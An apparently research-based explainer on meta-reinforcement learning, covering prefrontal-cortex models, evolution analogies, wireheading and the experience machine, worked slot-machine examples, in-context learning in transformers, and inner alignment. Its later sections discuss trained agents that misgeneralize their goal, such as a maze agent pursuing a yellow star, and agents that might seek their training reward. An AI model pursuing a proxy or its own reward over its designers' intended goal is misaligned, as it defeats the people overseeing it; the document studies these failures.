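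Another of their simulations shows that the learning inside the network is a different process from the learning that built it. The network's weights were fixed during the simulation, so it adapted only through changes in its activity. When the odds in a two-choice task changed often, it relied more on recent outcomes, as people do. Its learning rate, or how much it adjusted after each surprise, was orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used to adjust its weights in training.

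The proposal requires that the prefrontal network receive information about recent rewards. In most of the simulations this information is a number, but Wang and Kurth-Nelson point out that anything closely correlated with reward would work, such as the taste of juice. Dopamine might also carry the information. It would then act as both training reward and displayed reward, because it would change the network's connections and also be an input to the network.

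Wang and Kurth-Nelson applied this version to an experiment in which animals chose between two levers. When the experimenters blocked dopamine as one lever delivered food, the animals chose that lever less often afterward. When they triggered dopamine after a lever had failed to deliver food, the animals chose it more often. Wang and Kurth-Nelson produced similar shifts in a network with fixed weights by altering only the error signal in its input. The usual explanation is that the false dopamine signal strengthened or weakened connections. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's explanation is that it gave the cortex a false reading, much as Hubinger proposed giving an artificial agent one by changing the reward it sees. Both explanations predict what the animals did, so the experiment doesn't show which is correct.

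A later experiment on mice separates the two kinds of learning more directly. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained mice to lick one of two spouts for water. One spout was more likely to give water, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of daily sessions, the mice got better at following the changes. The researchers then used light to switch on a protein in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, for three seconds after every choice through 30 sessions. The protein stops connections between neurons from strengthening but leaves existing connections intact.

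In the first five days the five treated mice did about as well as five control mice. After that they fell behind, and they learned more slowly to use past rewards in their choices. But when Hattori and colleagues blocked the same process in mice that were already experts, the mice still adjusted from trial to trial. Silencing the region altogether did impair their choices. The proposal predicts this pattern, since it holds that changing connections are needed to build the fast learner and ongoing activity is needed to run it. The results support only part of the proposal, however, because the treatment delayed learning without abolishing it, and the experiment did not test whether dopamine drove the changes in the connections.

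In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned a rule that made recent reward a poor guide to where to go next. The rats foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two feeding ports. While a rat stayed in one patch, the ports it had visited became less likely to give a reward, and they recovered when it went elsewhere. Early on, the rats typically stayed until a patch was depleted. Later, they made short visits to a poorer patch and then returned to the rich one, even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them.

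The recorded activity changed along with the behaviour. In early sessions, activity related to the value of leaving moved in nearly opposite directions after a reward and after a miss. In late sessions, it moved towards leaving in both cases. Sun and colleagues did not interfere with the cortex, so they can't show that the change in activity caused the change in strategy. But the rats had plainly stopped treating each reward as a reason to repeat the same action and had learned to use it as evidence about the state of the maze.

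### Evolution, dopamine and cortex

If the proposal is right, a human life contains a learner inside a learner, and evolution is a third process around both.

| | Natural selection | Dopamine-driven learning | Learning in prefrontal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timescale | Generations | Many tasks in one life | A few trials of one task |
| What guides it | Inclusive fitness | Prediction errors about internal reward | Recent actions and rewards |
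| What changes | Gene frequencies | Connections between neurons | Patterns of firing |

Selection shapes the internal reward, the reward trains the prefrontal network, and the network learns the task at hand. Dopamine-driven learning is thus an inner loop relative to evolution and an outer loop relative to the prefrontal network's own learning, so it is unclear which loop we should compare with AI training.

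In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that people who reason from evolution to AI have chosen the wrong analogy. Selection directly adjusted only the brain's reward circuitry and learning machinery, and each brain then acquired its values from experience. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes a single step. When the brain dies, what it learned is lost except for what culture has passed on. AI developers have no reason to copy such a wasteful arrangement. They train one large network directly, much as reward trains one brain over a lifetime.

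Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of the same kind of system on different data, since a child born today learns from today's rewards. It is therefore unsurprising that they behave differently. Pope rejects the usual account of condoms and cheeseburgers, in which selection trained humans in one environment and modern life then deployed them in another. Pope's view seems right for most of what people want, since people do not inherit desires such as wanting to be an accountant. It works less well for the taste for sugar, which is part of the reward circuitry that selection fitted to an earlier environment.

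The meta-learners also complicate Pope's picture, because their developers do train an inner learner with an outer loop. Pope doubts that this kind of training will matter much, and cites a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, until other researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation. But that inner loop changed the network's weights, whereas the slot-machine network learns through its activity.

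A more important difference is that the slot-machine network receives the same number that trains it, while a brain receives an internal reward that selection made only as good a proxy for fitness as it needed to be. The network's closest biological counterpart is therefore the prefrontal cortex trained by dopamine, rather than a forager shaped by selection.

Some of Pope's critics accept the change of comparison but do not find it reassuring. They say that people fail to maximize their internal reward as well as their fitness. For example, many people refuse drugs they expect to be intensely pleasurable. An AI might likewise fail to maximize its training reward, and that reward might differ from what its designers intended. Byrnes distinguishes these two problems in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter revised in 2026. Outer alignment is agreement between the designer's intentions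 and the reward function. Inner alignment is agreement between the reward function and the value function, the learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring.

Pope grants that people do not maximize their reward, but thinks the link between reward and values is fairly straightforward at this level. People tend to care about the sorts of things they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to rid the world of dogs if she gained great power over the future.

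If people don't pursue their internal reward, then seeing a score is not enough to make a learner want it. People may not pursue fitness because they never perceived it, but that can't explain indifference to a reward that their brains receive and learn from all day.

### Rats, drugs and the experience machine

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a small electric current into their own brains. When the electrode was in certain places, above all the septal area near the middle of the brain, the rats pressed repeatedly, and they stopped when the experimenters turned the current off. In later experiments some rats pressed for 24 hours without stopping to eat or rest, until they collapsed. The lever let the rats directly control something very like their internal reward, and they pressed it instead of doing what that reward normally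 leads an animal to do, such as eating.

The rats certainly wanted to press the lever, but we can't infer that they enjoyed the result. In their work, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separate wanting a reward from liking it. A rat that likes a taste licks its lips, much as a human baby does. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still licked their lips when they tasted sugar, although they no longer sought out food and would have starved if nobody had fed them. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine worked harder for something sweet but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

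The formula for the prediction error suggests how wanting might keep growing. When a rat eats ordinary food, $V$ rises until it matches the reward from the food, and the error disappears. If the current adds directly to the error, the error persists however high $V$ rises. Every press still registers as better than expected, so the estimated value of pressing keeps growing. This can happen even if the rat has no notion of reward and no plan to get more of it.

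Drugs similarly let people change their internal reward directly. Braithwaite and Schwartz (2022), in *Misalignment of Reward Response With Healthful Behavior*, argue that rich societies also offer many milder, evolutionarily new rewards, and that some are potent enough to change the brain's reward circuitry in ways that resemble addiction. They blame these changes for overeating and sedentary lives.

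Yet most people who could easily get heroin don't take it. A forum post, *AGI and Wireheading*, suggests that this is because they have never tried it. Such a person can predict that the drug will feel wonderful, but the prediction is indirect and theoretical, and a worry about neglecting her family can outweigh it. After one dose, her brain has a memory linking the thought of taking the drug to an extremely high reward, and it constantly brings that thought to mind.

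The post exaggerates how quickly this happens. James Anthony and colleagues estimated in 1994, from a US national survey, that about 23 per cent of people who had ever used heroin and about 17 per cent of those who had used cocaine had become dependent on the drug. Most users experienced the reward directly without becoming dependent on it. But the minority who did is far too large to dismiss, and the contrast between before and after use is real for them.

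In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give you any experiences you liked, without squalor or health risks, while you floated in a tank believing that it was all really happening. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 13 per cent said they would enter the machine and 77 per cent said they would not. Dan Weijers asked students a similar question, and 84 per cent rejected the machine.

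Some of this refusal is attachment to the life one already has. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay, and when he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent did. More students should have wanted to leave if people cared above all about contact with reality. But about half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to leave, which hardly anyone should have done if people cared only about the quality of their experiences.

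The survey question was about an imaginary device, and people may doubt that it would work. Nozick also offered good experiences, which may not be the same as a high internal reward, since wanting and liking can occur separately. The surveys are still hard to reconcile with the idea that people's overriding aim is to feel as good as possible.

### Valuing what was rewarded, or seeking reward badly

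On one reading of this evidence, people come to value the things that brought them reward, and reward itself has no special place among their values. When something good happens, the brain credits whatever it was representing at the time. A boy whose grandmother feeds him and makes him laugh comes to care about his grandmother. He may also notice that he likes feeling good and come to want that for its own sake, as one desire among many. Other things being equal, he would enjoy more reward, but he would not abandon his grandmother to get it. Alex Turner has developed a reading of this kind into a general thesis about trained agents.

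The other reading is that people do pursue reward, but are bad at it. We can't add up the rewards of a whole future, so we imagine a few vivid scenes and go by how they feel. When someone considers entering the machine, she pictures her children finding her in the tank, and the horror of that scene outweighs decades of bliss that she pictures much less clearly. Defenders of this reading expect people to come closer to maximizing reward as they get better at reasoning. They point to rich hedonists with plenty of spare time, who say they love new experiences in general.

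Both readings can explain the refusal, so we need a case where they differ. Suppose a button would give you the greatest possible reward for the rest of your life, kill someone you love, and erase your memory of having pressed it. Most people say they would not press it. They don't seem to be mistaken about the reward, because they accept that they would feel wonderful and never know what they had done.

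A defender of the second reading can answer that the thought of killing someone feels terrible now, and that the brain uses this feeling as its forecast. But then "pursuing reward" only means acting on $V$, the learned estimate, whatever reward the plan would bring. Everyone who acts on learned values does that, including the boy who stays with his grandmother, so the two readings no longer differ. They differ only if the second reading predicts that people will revise their choice once they are convinced that the estimate is too low. The philosophers in the 2020 survey are a rough test, since few people have thought harder about the machine, and most of these philosophers still refuse it. The test is only rough because philosophers commonly encounter the machine as an argument against hedonism.

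The first reading better fits the choices people make at a distance from the reward. It needs an addition to cover the rats and the addicts, whose values changed after they gained control of the signal. Contact with a very strong reward can create a new desire that crowds out the old ones, even in someone who never aimed at reward. People often know this about themselves and can use that knowledge to protect what they care about now, as when a woman refuses heroin because she expects to crave it afterwards.

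## How a memory-based meta-learner uses the reward it is shown

When a task is simple enough, we can write down the best rule for how a memory-based meta-learner should use the reward it is shown, and then compare that rule with what a trained network does. In these cases the reward serves mainly as evidence about the task. Nobody can write down the best rule for using the internal reward that a human brain receives.

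### The training procedure

Duan and colleagues call their method RL², because one reinforcement learning algorithm produces another. Wang and colleagues arrived at essentially the same method in the same year. Both run this loop:

1. Draw a task at random and clear the network's memory.
2. At each step, give the network the current observation, its last action and its last reward. The network updates its memory and picks an action.
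3. Keep the memory until the task is over, even if the task contains several episodes.
4. After a batch of tasks, adjust the weights to raise the total reward, and return to step 1.

Duan and colleagues also feed in a flag that marks the end of an episode. In their slot-machine tasks, Wang and colleagues feed in the number of the current pull.

The networks are recurrent, which means that part of what they compute at one step comes back as an input at the next. If $h_t$ is this memory, $m$ is a task and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection from which the tasks come, we can write the outer loop's objective for the weights $\theta$ in a way that shows both uses of the reward:

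$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right], \quad \text{where} \quad h_t = g_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}) \quad \text{and} \quad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

The same number appears here twice, as the training reward in the sum and, one step later, as the displayed reward inside $g_\theta$. Nothing in the set-up marks the displayed reward as desirable. For an untrained network it is just another numerical input, like the pull counter, and the network learns to use it only through training.

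### Ten pulls by hand

Suppose a slot machine has a left arm and a right arm. One pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2. At the start of each lifetime the experimenter decides at random which is which, and the agent then gets ten pulls. (Wang and colleagues used an easier version, with odds of 0.9 and 0.1, and a harder one, with 0.75 and 0.25.)

A policy that can't see its payouts earns 0.5 per pull on average, or 5 in a lifetime.

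A very simple policy that does see them is to stay after a win and switch after a loss. The first pull is still a guess and earns 0.5. If the agent is on the good arm, it wins and stays with probability 0.8. If it is on the bad arm, it loses and moves to the good one, also with probability 0.8. So on every later pull it has the good arm with probability 0.8, and it earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The total is

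$$0.5 + 9 \times 0.68 = 6.62.$$

This policy remembers only the last payout, and an agent with a longer memory can do better. A win on the left arm is four times as likely if left is the good arm as it is if left is the bad one. So is a loss on the right arm. Each of these outcomes multiplies the odds in favour of left by four, and each of the opposite outcomes divides them by four. If $d$ is the number of outcomes that favour left minus the number that favour right, then

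$$P(\text{left is good} \mid \text{history}) = \frac{4^d}{1 + 4^d}.$$

The start of one lifetime might go as follows.

| Pull | Arm | Payout | $d$ afterwards | Probability that left is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Left | 1 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Left | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Left | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Right | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Left | 1 | 2 | 0.94 |

The stay-or-switch policy would have abandoned the left arm after the third pull, when the odds still favoured that arm four to one. The agent earned nothing on the fifth pull, but it learned as much as it would have from a win on the left arm.

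The best policy pulls whichever arm $d$ favours and guesses when $d$ is zero. Its chance of choosing the good arm is 0.5 on the first pull, 0.8 on the second and third, 0.896 on the fourth and fifth, and 0.98 by the tenth. It earns 7.21 on average over the lifetime, while an agent that knew the good arm from the start would earn 8. Always guessing would earn 3 points less than knowing the good arm. By using the payouts it sees, the best policy gains back 2.21 of those points, and the stay-or-switch policy gains back 1.62.

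To follow the best policy, a network needs only to store $d$ and check whether it is above or below zero. So even if the network follows this policy perfectly, we can't tell from its pulls whether it is pursuing the payouts or the good arm unless an experimenter separates the two, for instance by inverting the displayed reward.

In another task from Wang and colleagues, the right response to a payout had even less to do with how rewarding it was. The agent had five pulls on eleven arms. Nine arms always paid 1, and one target arm paid 5. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target, so a payout of 0.2 meant that the target was the second arm. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, although it was a poor choice for immediate reward, and then pulled the target for the remaining four pulls. This earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. An agent that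 tries the ordinary arms one by one until it hits the target averages only 11.

A habit of repeating whichever actions gave high rewards couldn't produce this behaviour. The network never went back to the eleventh arm, and a reward of 0.9 from it was no more useful than a reward of 0.2, because each identified the target equally well. But the network did give up some reward at the start to gain more later, and its choices are what we would expect of an agent trying to maximize its total reward.

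### Why training leads towards Bayesian inference

The calculation with $d$ is an example of Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and raises or lowers it according to how well that hypothesis predicted the data. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how this can arise in the network without anyone programming it in.

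If the network pulls left first in 1,000 lifetimes of the ten-pull task, left will be the good arm in about 500 of them and give a reward in about 400 of those. In the other 500, left is the bad arm and gives a reward in about 100. The network has received identical inputs in all 500 lifetimes where the first pull was rewarded, so it has to respond the same way in each. A change in the weights that makes it more likely to stay on the left will help in 400 of these lifetimes and hurt in 100. Because the tasks are drawn at random, the lifetimes already occur in the right proportions, and averaging over the batch gives staying the same four-to-one support that Bayes' rule would.

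In general, a network that predicts its next payout as well as its inputs allow will average over all the tasks it might be in:

$$P(r_t \mid \text{history}, a_t) = \sum_m P(m \mid \text{history})\, P(r_t \mid m, a_t).$$

After one win on the left, this gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for another win there. Ortega and colleagues call the inference amortized because the calculation is done in advance, during training, and the finished network only has to run. Choosing actions is harder than predicting, because training must improve the same policy that generates the data. If training reaches the maximum, the network is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy with the same information earns more reward on average over those tasks.

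The theory also predicts what the memory should contain. Someone predicting tosses of a coin with an unknown bias needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, and can forget their order. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states, which formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of possible counts.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose fourteen 20-step tasks, ten in prediction and four with two-armed slot machines, for which they could compute the best solution exactly. The trained networks' predictions and earnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

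Mikulik and colleagues also compared the two kinds of agent internally, by training one network to translate a meta-learner's memory into the optimal agent's record of the evidence and another to translate in the opposite direction. The first translation was accurate. The second was less accurate, probably because the meta-learners distinguished some histories that the optimal agent treats alike, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. On the slot machines, however, the memories of untrained networks often matched the optimal record about as closely as those of trained ones. A large random network tends to end up in a different state after each history, and a translator can learn to recover the counts from that state. For the slot machines, the networks' behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than their memories that they work like the optimal agent.

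All of this depends on how close training comes to the maximum. Duan and colleagues compared their networks with the Gittins index, a method that gives the best choice for slot machines with independent arms when later rewards count for less. With five arms and ten pulls, the network earned an average reward of 6.7 and an approximation to the index earned 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the index 463.7. The same kind of network matched the index when the researchers trained it to copy the index's choices, so it could carry out the better strategy even though training on total reward had not produced it.

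Networks also perform worse outside their training conditions. In the sequence-prediction experiments of *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), every model did worse on sequences longer than those it had trained on. An explicit calculation with Bayes' rule would have no such limit. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the theory's two conditions, that the network can represent the Bayesian solution and that training converges fully.

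Bayesian inference also determines only what the agent should expect, not how it should act. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between them because it considers only the average payout. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that people often are not indifferent, and changes the training procedure so that networks become sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge. Such a network can interpret its payouts as before and still choose differently, because the outer loop has rewarded it for using them differently.

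### The task as a hidden state

The network never observes which task it has drawn, so it faces a partially observed decision problem. The usual solution is to keep a *belief state*, a probability for each possibility the agent can't rule out, and to choose actions based on it.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, treat the identity of the task as the hidden part of the state. If $b_t(m)$ is the probability of task $m$ at step $t$, the update for an agent that can otherwise see its state is

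$$b_{t+1}(m) \propto b_t(m)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid m, s_t, a_t)\, P(r_t \mid m, s_t, a_t).$$

The new state and the reward each enter this formula as a factor that measures how likely it was under task $m$. For updating the belief, reward is therefore one more observation. How informative it is depends on the tasks. At a slot machine, all the information about the task comes from the reward. In mazes that differ in their walls, most of it comes from the agent's view of the walls.

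Alver and Precup tested whether a meta-learner's memory carries a belief about the task. They trained one agent in the ordinary way and another whose memory they erased after every episode. From the second episode on, they told the second agent which task it was in. If memory does carry such a belief, the two agents should do equally well. On a two-armed machine where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both averaged 9.5 out of 10, the most an agent can expect when its first pull is a guess. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second.

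The experiment shows that knowing the task is enough to reproduce the ordinary agent's performance. The ordinary agent's memory may still have held other information. Inference was also about as easy as it can be, because there were only two tasks and neither involved randomness.

The account explains some failures that other researchers had reported. RL² agents do poorly when rewards are rare, which Alver and Precup attribute to the agents having nothing to update their beliefs with. Another agent, which had learned to make a simulated four-legged robot run forwards, could not adapt when the reward was for running backwards, a possibility its training tasks had never included. No amount of evidence can persuade a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis zero probability, and a network trained this way is in much the same position, even when it can see its reward clearly.

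### Acting on rewards alone

In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose only inputs were their past rewards and past actions, with no camera images or readings of position or speed.

Suppose an agent moves along a line, and its reward is minus its distance to a target. A reward of −5 means the target is five steps away, but it could be in either direction. If the agent steps to the right and gets −6, the target must now be six steps to the left. The fall in reward is as useful as a rise would have been, because either one shows which direction the target is in.

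In research by Byrd and colleagues, the task stays the same and the reward shows where the agent is, whereas at the slot machine it shows which task the agent is in. They compared policies that saw only the reward with policies that saw the full state. The reward-only policy achieved 95 per cent of the full-state policy's performance at moving a point to a target in two dimensions, 66 per cent at balancing a pole on a cart, and 70 per cent at driving a car round a track. The car sometimes drifted off the centre line, and the policy used the change in reward to correct its course.

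The reward-only policy does much worse as the number of dimensions grows. With a point moving in one dimension, it earned 98.7 per cent of the maximum. It earned 95.9 per cent in three dimensions, 86.0 per cent in five and 57.2 per cent in six, while policies that could see the state stayed above 99 per cent throughout. Each reward is a single number, so an agent in a larger space has to take more probing steps to work out its position. By a theorem, 2D + 1 successive readings are in principle enough to reconstruct a D-dimensional state, provided that the readings vary smoothly with the state. That makes 13 readings in six dimensions, and the agent loses reward while it collects them.

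The reward also has to be dense, meaning that it changes informatively almost everywhere. The original driving game had a sparse reward, so the researchers replaced it with one that depended at every moment on the car's distance from the next waypoint and its angle to the track. A reward given only at the finish could not have guided the agent during most of the drive.

Besides rewarding the policies during training, the researchers added a term that pulled each action towards the choice of an expert policy that could see the state. This term made little difference in the two simpler tasks but a large difference in driving, where leaving the track ends the episode. The percentages therefore show how well an agent can use its reward to choose actions, but they are weaker evidence of whether it could learn to do so without an expert.

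The policy sees no images, so changing the graphics doesn't affect it. Byrd and colleagues moved the driving policy from a flat view of the track to a three-dimensional one, and then to a simulated robot in scans of real buildings, without retraining it. They also ran the pole-balancing policy on rewards that a separate network had estimated from images, and it kept 88 per cent of its score. The policy used these estimates in the same way as the real reward, and did well because they were mostly right.

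### The Adaptive Agent

The early meta-learners were small, and their tasks differed in a few numerical parameters. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used the same approach to train an agent, AdA, in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz trace the development from RL² to AdA.

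Each of AdA's tasks has a goal and a set of rules about what objects do. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when the two come near each other. The designers can hide some of the rules, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each and keeps its memory between them. Its inputs include its first-person view, a description of the goal, the previous action and the previous reward.

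Ordinary recurrent networks failed to adapt in this world. AdA uses a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, which can directly access stored records of earlier steps. The team also kept training it on tasks at the edge of what it could do. After training, with its weights fixed, AdA could work out unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as fast as human players who had practised in the same world.

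The displayed reward plays a smaller part here than at the slot machine. AdA receives a description of its goal and earns reward only while the goal is satisfied. It doesn't know the rules at first, but it learns much about them by watching objects vanish and appear, so the reward input mostly confirms that a plan has worked.

AdA is also trained to predict the rewards of the next few steps and the total reward still to come. Wang and colleagues' networks had an output that predicted the total too. These predictions help the training procedure identify which actions turned out better than expected. Because they learn to make these predictions, such networks probably carry information about future reward as well as past reward, but a network can predict reward without choosing its actions in order to get it.

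### Transformers and language models

Researchers now usually call this kind of adaptation *in-context reinforcement learning*, where the context is the earlier input that a model can draw on. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define the term as using past interaction, while the weights stay fixed, to infer a task's structure and choose better actions. The context must contain evidence that improves later decisions, so a prompt alone is not enough.

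Some newer training methods, unlike RL², adjust the weights to make the model's actions match a set of examples. In algorithm distillation, a transformer learns to imitate the records of another learning algorithm gradually improving at a task. In the decision-pretrained transformer method, researchers show a model a series of actions and rewards from some task and train it to name the best action. In both methods, the displayed reward appears only in the context, and the training reward, if we can call it that, is a score for correct imitation. A network can therefore learn to use a reward as evidence without any training to raise it.

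These models can perform like Bayesian reasoners without being exactly Bayesian. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared decision-pretrained transformers and two variants with Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one. Theorists had shown that the transformers should match Thompson sampling under ideal conditions.

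If each arm of a slot machine has fixed odds, a Bayesian's choices don't depend on whether the wins came early or late. Chen and colleagues took 5,000 slot-machine problems and sorted each history so that the smallest rewards came first, and the models' choices shifted systematically. The choices also shifted when the researchers replaced the individual rewards from each arm with values close to that arm's average, keeping the totals the same. The shift from averaging remained when they rebuilt the network so that it could not respond to order.

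Another test used the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. If it expected new evidence to make it favour the left arm more on average, it should already favour that arm more. The two variants could generate imaginary continuations of their own histories. In nearly every setting, their choices after these continuations differed on average from their current ones.

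With 5,000 cases, a test of this kind can detect shifts too small to matter in practice. One of the variants earned almost exactly what Thompson sampling did on one type of slot machine. Thompson sampling also differs from the Bayes-optimal policy that training on total reward is meant to produce, so these results don't contradict those of Mikulik and colleagues. They do show that a good score is weak evidence of how a model calculates its choices. A model may respond to features of its reward history that carry no information about the task, such as a recent run of wins.

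Researchers only partly understand what the networks compute instead. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments and examined how it chose its actions. The model stored intermediate results in its memory as it worked and looked them up when it had to decide. It did not simply keep a running value for each action, nor did it plan ahead with a model of its surroundings in the standard way.

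Old evidence can also become misleading. Suppose that in a longer version of the slot-machine task, the arms swap odds without warning when $d$ is 5. An agent that assumes fixed odds will need about eight more pulls, on average, to stop favoring the arm that is now worse. The stay-or-switch policy, which did worse while the odds were fixed, will move to the other arm almost at once. Run and Ding argue that most evaluations miss this problem because they test whether an agent improves with more context, not whether it can tell which parts of its context are out of date. Training on tasks that change can help, as it did for Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network, which learned to rely more on recent outcomes when the odds changed often.

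Developers may also create a meta-learner unintentionally. Ortega and colleagues show that a system with limited memory, learning from one long stream of data, must repeatedly return to some of its memory states. The stretches of data between these returns can then act like separate tasks, so ordinary training on the stream becomes meta-training. They warn that designers can't easily control what such a system learns to learn.

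Language models can adapt to reward without being trained on slot-machine tasks. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) asked a model to attempt a task, gave its answer a numerical score, and put both into the next prompt. They repeated this over many rounds without changing the weights, and the answers improved as the record of attempts and scores grew. They conclude that the model was optimizing the reward during this process. A more modest explanation could also account for the improvement, which is that the model used the scores to identify which earlier attempts were worth imitating and built on those.

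The answers improved even when the same model produced the scores. Such scores add no outside information, so the gain presumably came from judgement that the model already had but had not fully used in its first attempts. Neither version used the scores in the prompt to update the model's weights. The model had already learned, from text and from whatever later training its developers gave it, how to use scores.

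## What learners pursue when fitness is withheld or handed to them

The slot-machine network performs at chance when researchers remove the reward from its inputs, because nothing else it receives distinguishes a good arm from a bad one. The forager could not observe her fitness either, but she could see, smell and taste things that correlated with it. Some researchers have put artificial learners in her position. Others have given learners fitness itself as their reward, which never happened in nature.

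### Slot machines that hide their payouts

In *What is inner alignment?*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a form of meta-learning in which the network receives observations but no rewards while it acts. At the end of each lifetime, the training procedure adds up the rewards and adjusts the network's weights to raise the total.

Such a network can do well on new tasks only by detecting features of its observations that correlate with reward. Leike describes this as learning its own version of the reward function, in a form that outsiders may find hard to inspect. Leike calls the network misaligned if its version differs from the desired reward function on the tasks it encounters after training.

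Leike's simplest example is a slot machine whose arms return an observation $o$ in place of a payout. The reward is $r = f(o)$, where $f$ never changes and the network never sees $r$. To put numbers on this, suppose that each arm always returns the same number, such as the sweetness of a fruit, and that $f(o) = 4o - o^2$. Reward then rises with sweetness up to 2 and falls beyond it. If every fruit in training has a sweetness between 0 and 1, the network never encounters the fall. It might learn the rule $\hat{f}(o) = 3o$, which ranks any two training arms correctly. After training, it gets ten pulls on this machine:

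| Arm | Sweetness $o$ | True reward $f(o)$ | Network's estimate $\hat{f}(o)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | 4 | 0 | 12 |

The network tries both arms, then pulls the right one eight more times and finishes with a total of 3. An agent that saw its payouts could try both arms, go back to the left one and finish with 27.

Displaying the reward removes this failure because the network can compare rewards and no longer needs its own version of $f$. The display can't prevent the first bad pull, since the reward arrives after the choice. The network must also have learned to rely on the displayed reward. If it saw both sweetness and reward throughout training, choosing by sweetness would have worked just as well, and it might have learned to ignore the reward. Wang and colleagues' networks couldn't rely on a cue like sweetness, because their arms differed only in reward.

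The best experimental example Leike knew of was by Koch, Langosco and colleagues in 2021. They trained an agent in mazes where it earned a reward for reaching a gem that was always yellow. When they later offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently went to the star. Leike concedes that nobody could reasonably expect the agent to know that shape mattered and colour didn't. The problem is that it pursued the wrong object competently. Showing the agent its reward could have corrected this after a maze or two, if it had learned to change course when no reward appeared.

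Human taste fits the same pattern, with refined sugar in place of the arm with a sweetness of 4. People made refined sugar themselves, and Leike warns that a trained policy can likewise cause the shift that misleads it. For example, a game-playing program whose toxic language drives away users may be left with people who prefer other games, whose winning conditions it misunderstands. Leike proposes detecting such shifts and retraining the network with a reward function that its designers trust on the new tasks. This would update the training reward without showing it to the network.

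### Evolved networks with no reward in their lifetime

An experiment by Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, is closer to biology, because its outer loop is an evolutionary algorithm. Each network starts life with random weights and changes them at every step. The rule for these changes extends an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. For the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, with activities $o_i$ and $o_j$, the change is

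$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(A\,o_i o_j + B\,o_i + C\,o_j + D).$$

The algorithm picks $\eta$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ separately for every connection, favouring values that give a high score over a whole lifetime. The network never receives that score, and the rule doesn't include a reward.

In one test, the network controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and its score was the distance the robot walked in 1,000 steps. The network evolved on an undamaged robot and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested it on a robot with a damaged left front leg. For comparison, they also evolved networks with fixed weights on the first two robots.

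| Robot | Met during evolution? | Distance with self-adjusting weights | Distance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

The self-adjusting network was slower on familiar bodies but could still walk on the new one. Its weights settled in 30 to 80 steps, and they recovered after the researchers set a third of them to zero. In a car-racing game, the same method scored 872 on new tracks, compared with 711 for fixed weights. The robot figures are for the best networks from a single evolutionary run, and performance on the unfamiliar body varied a lot between networks.

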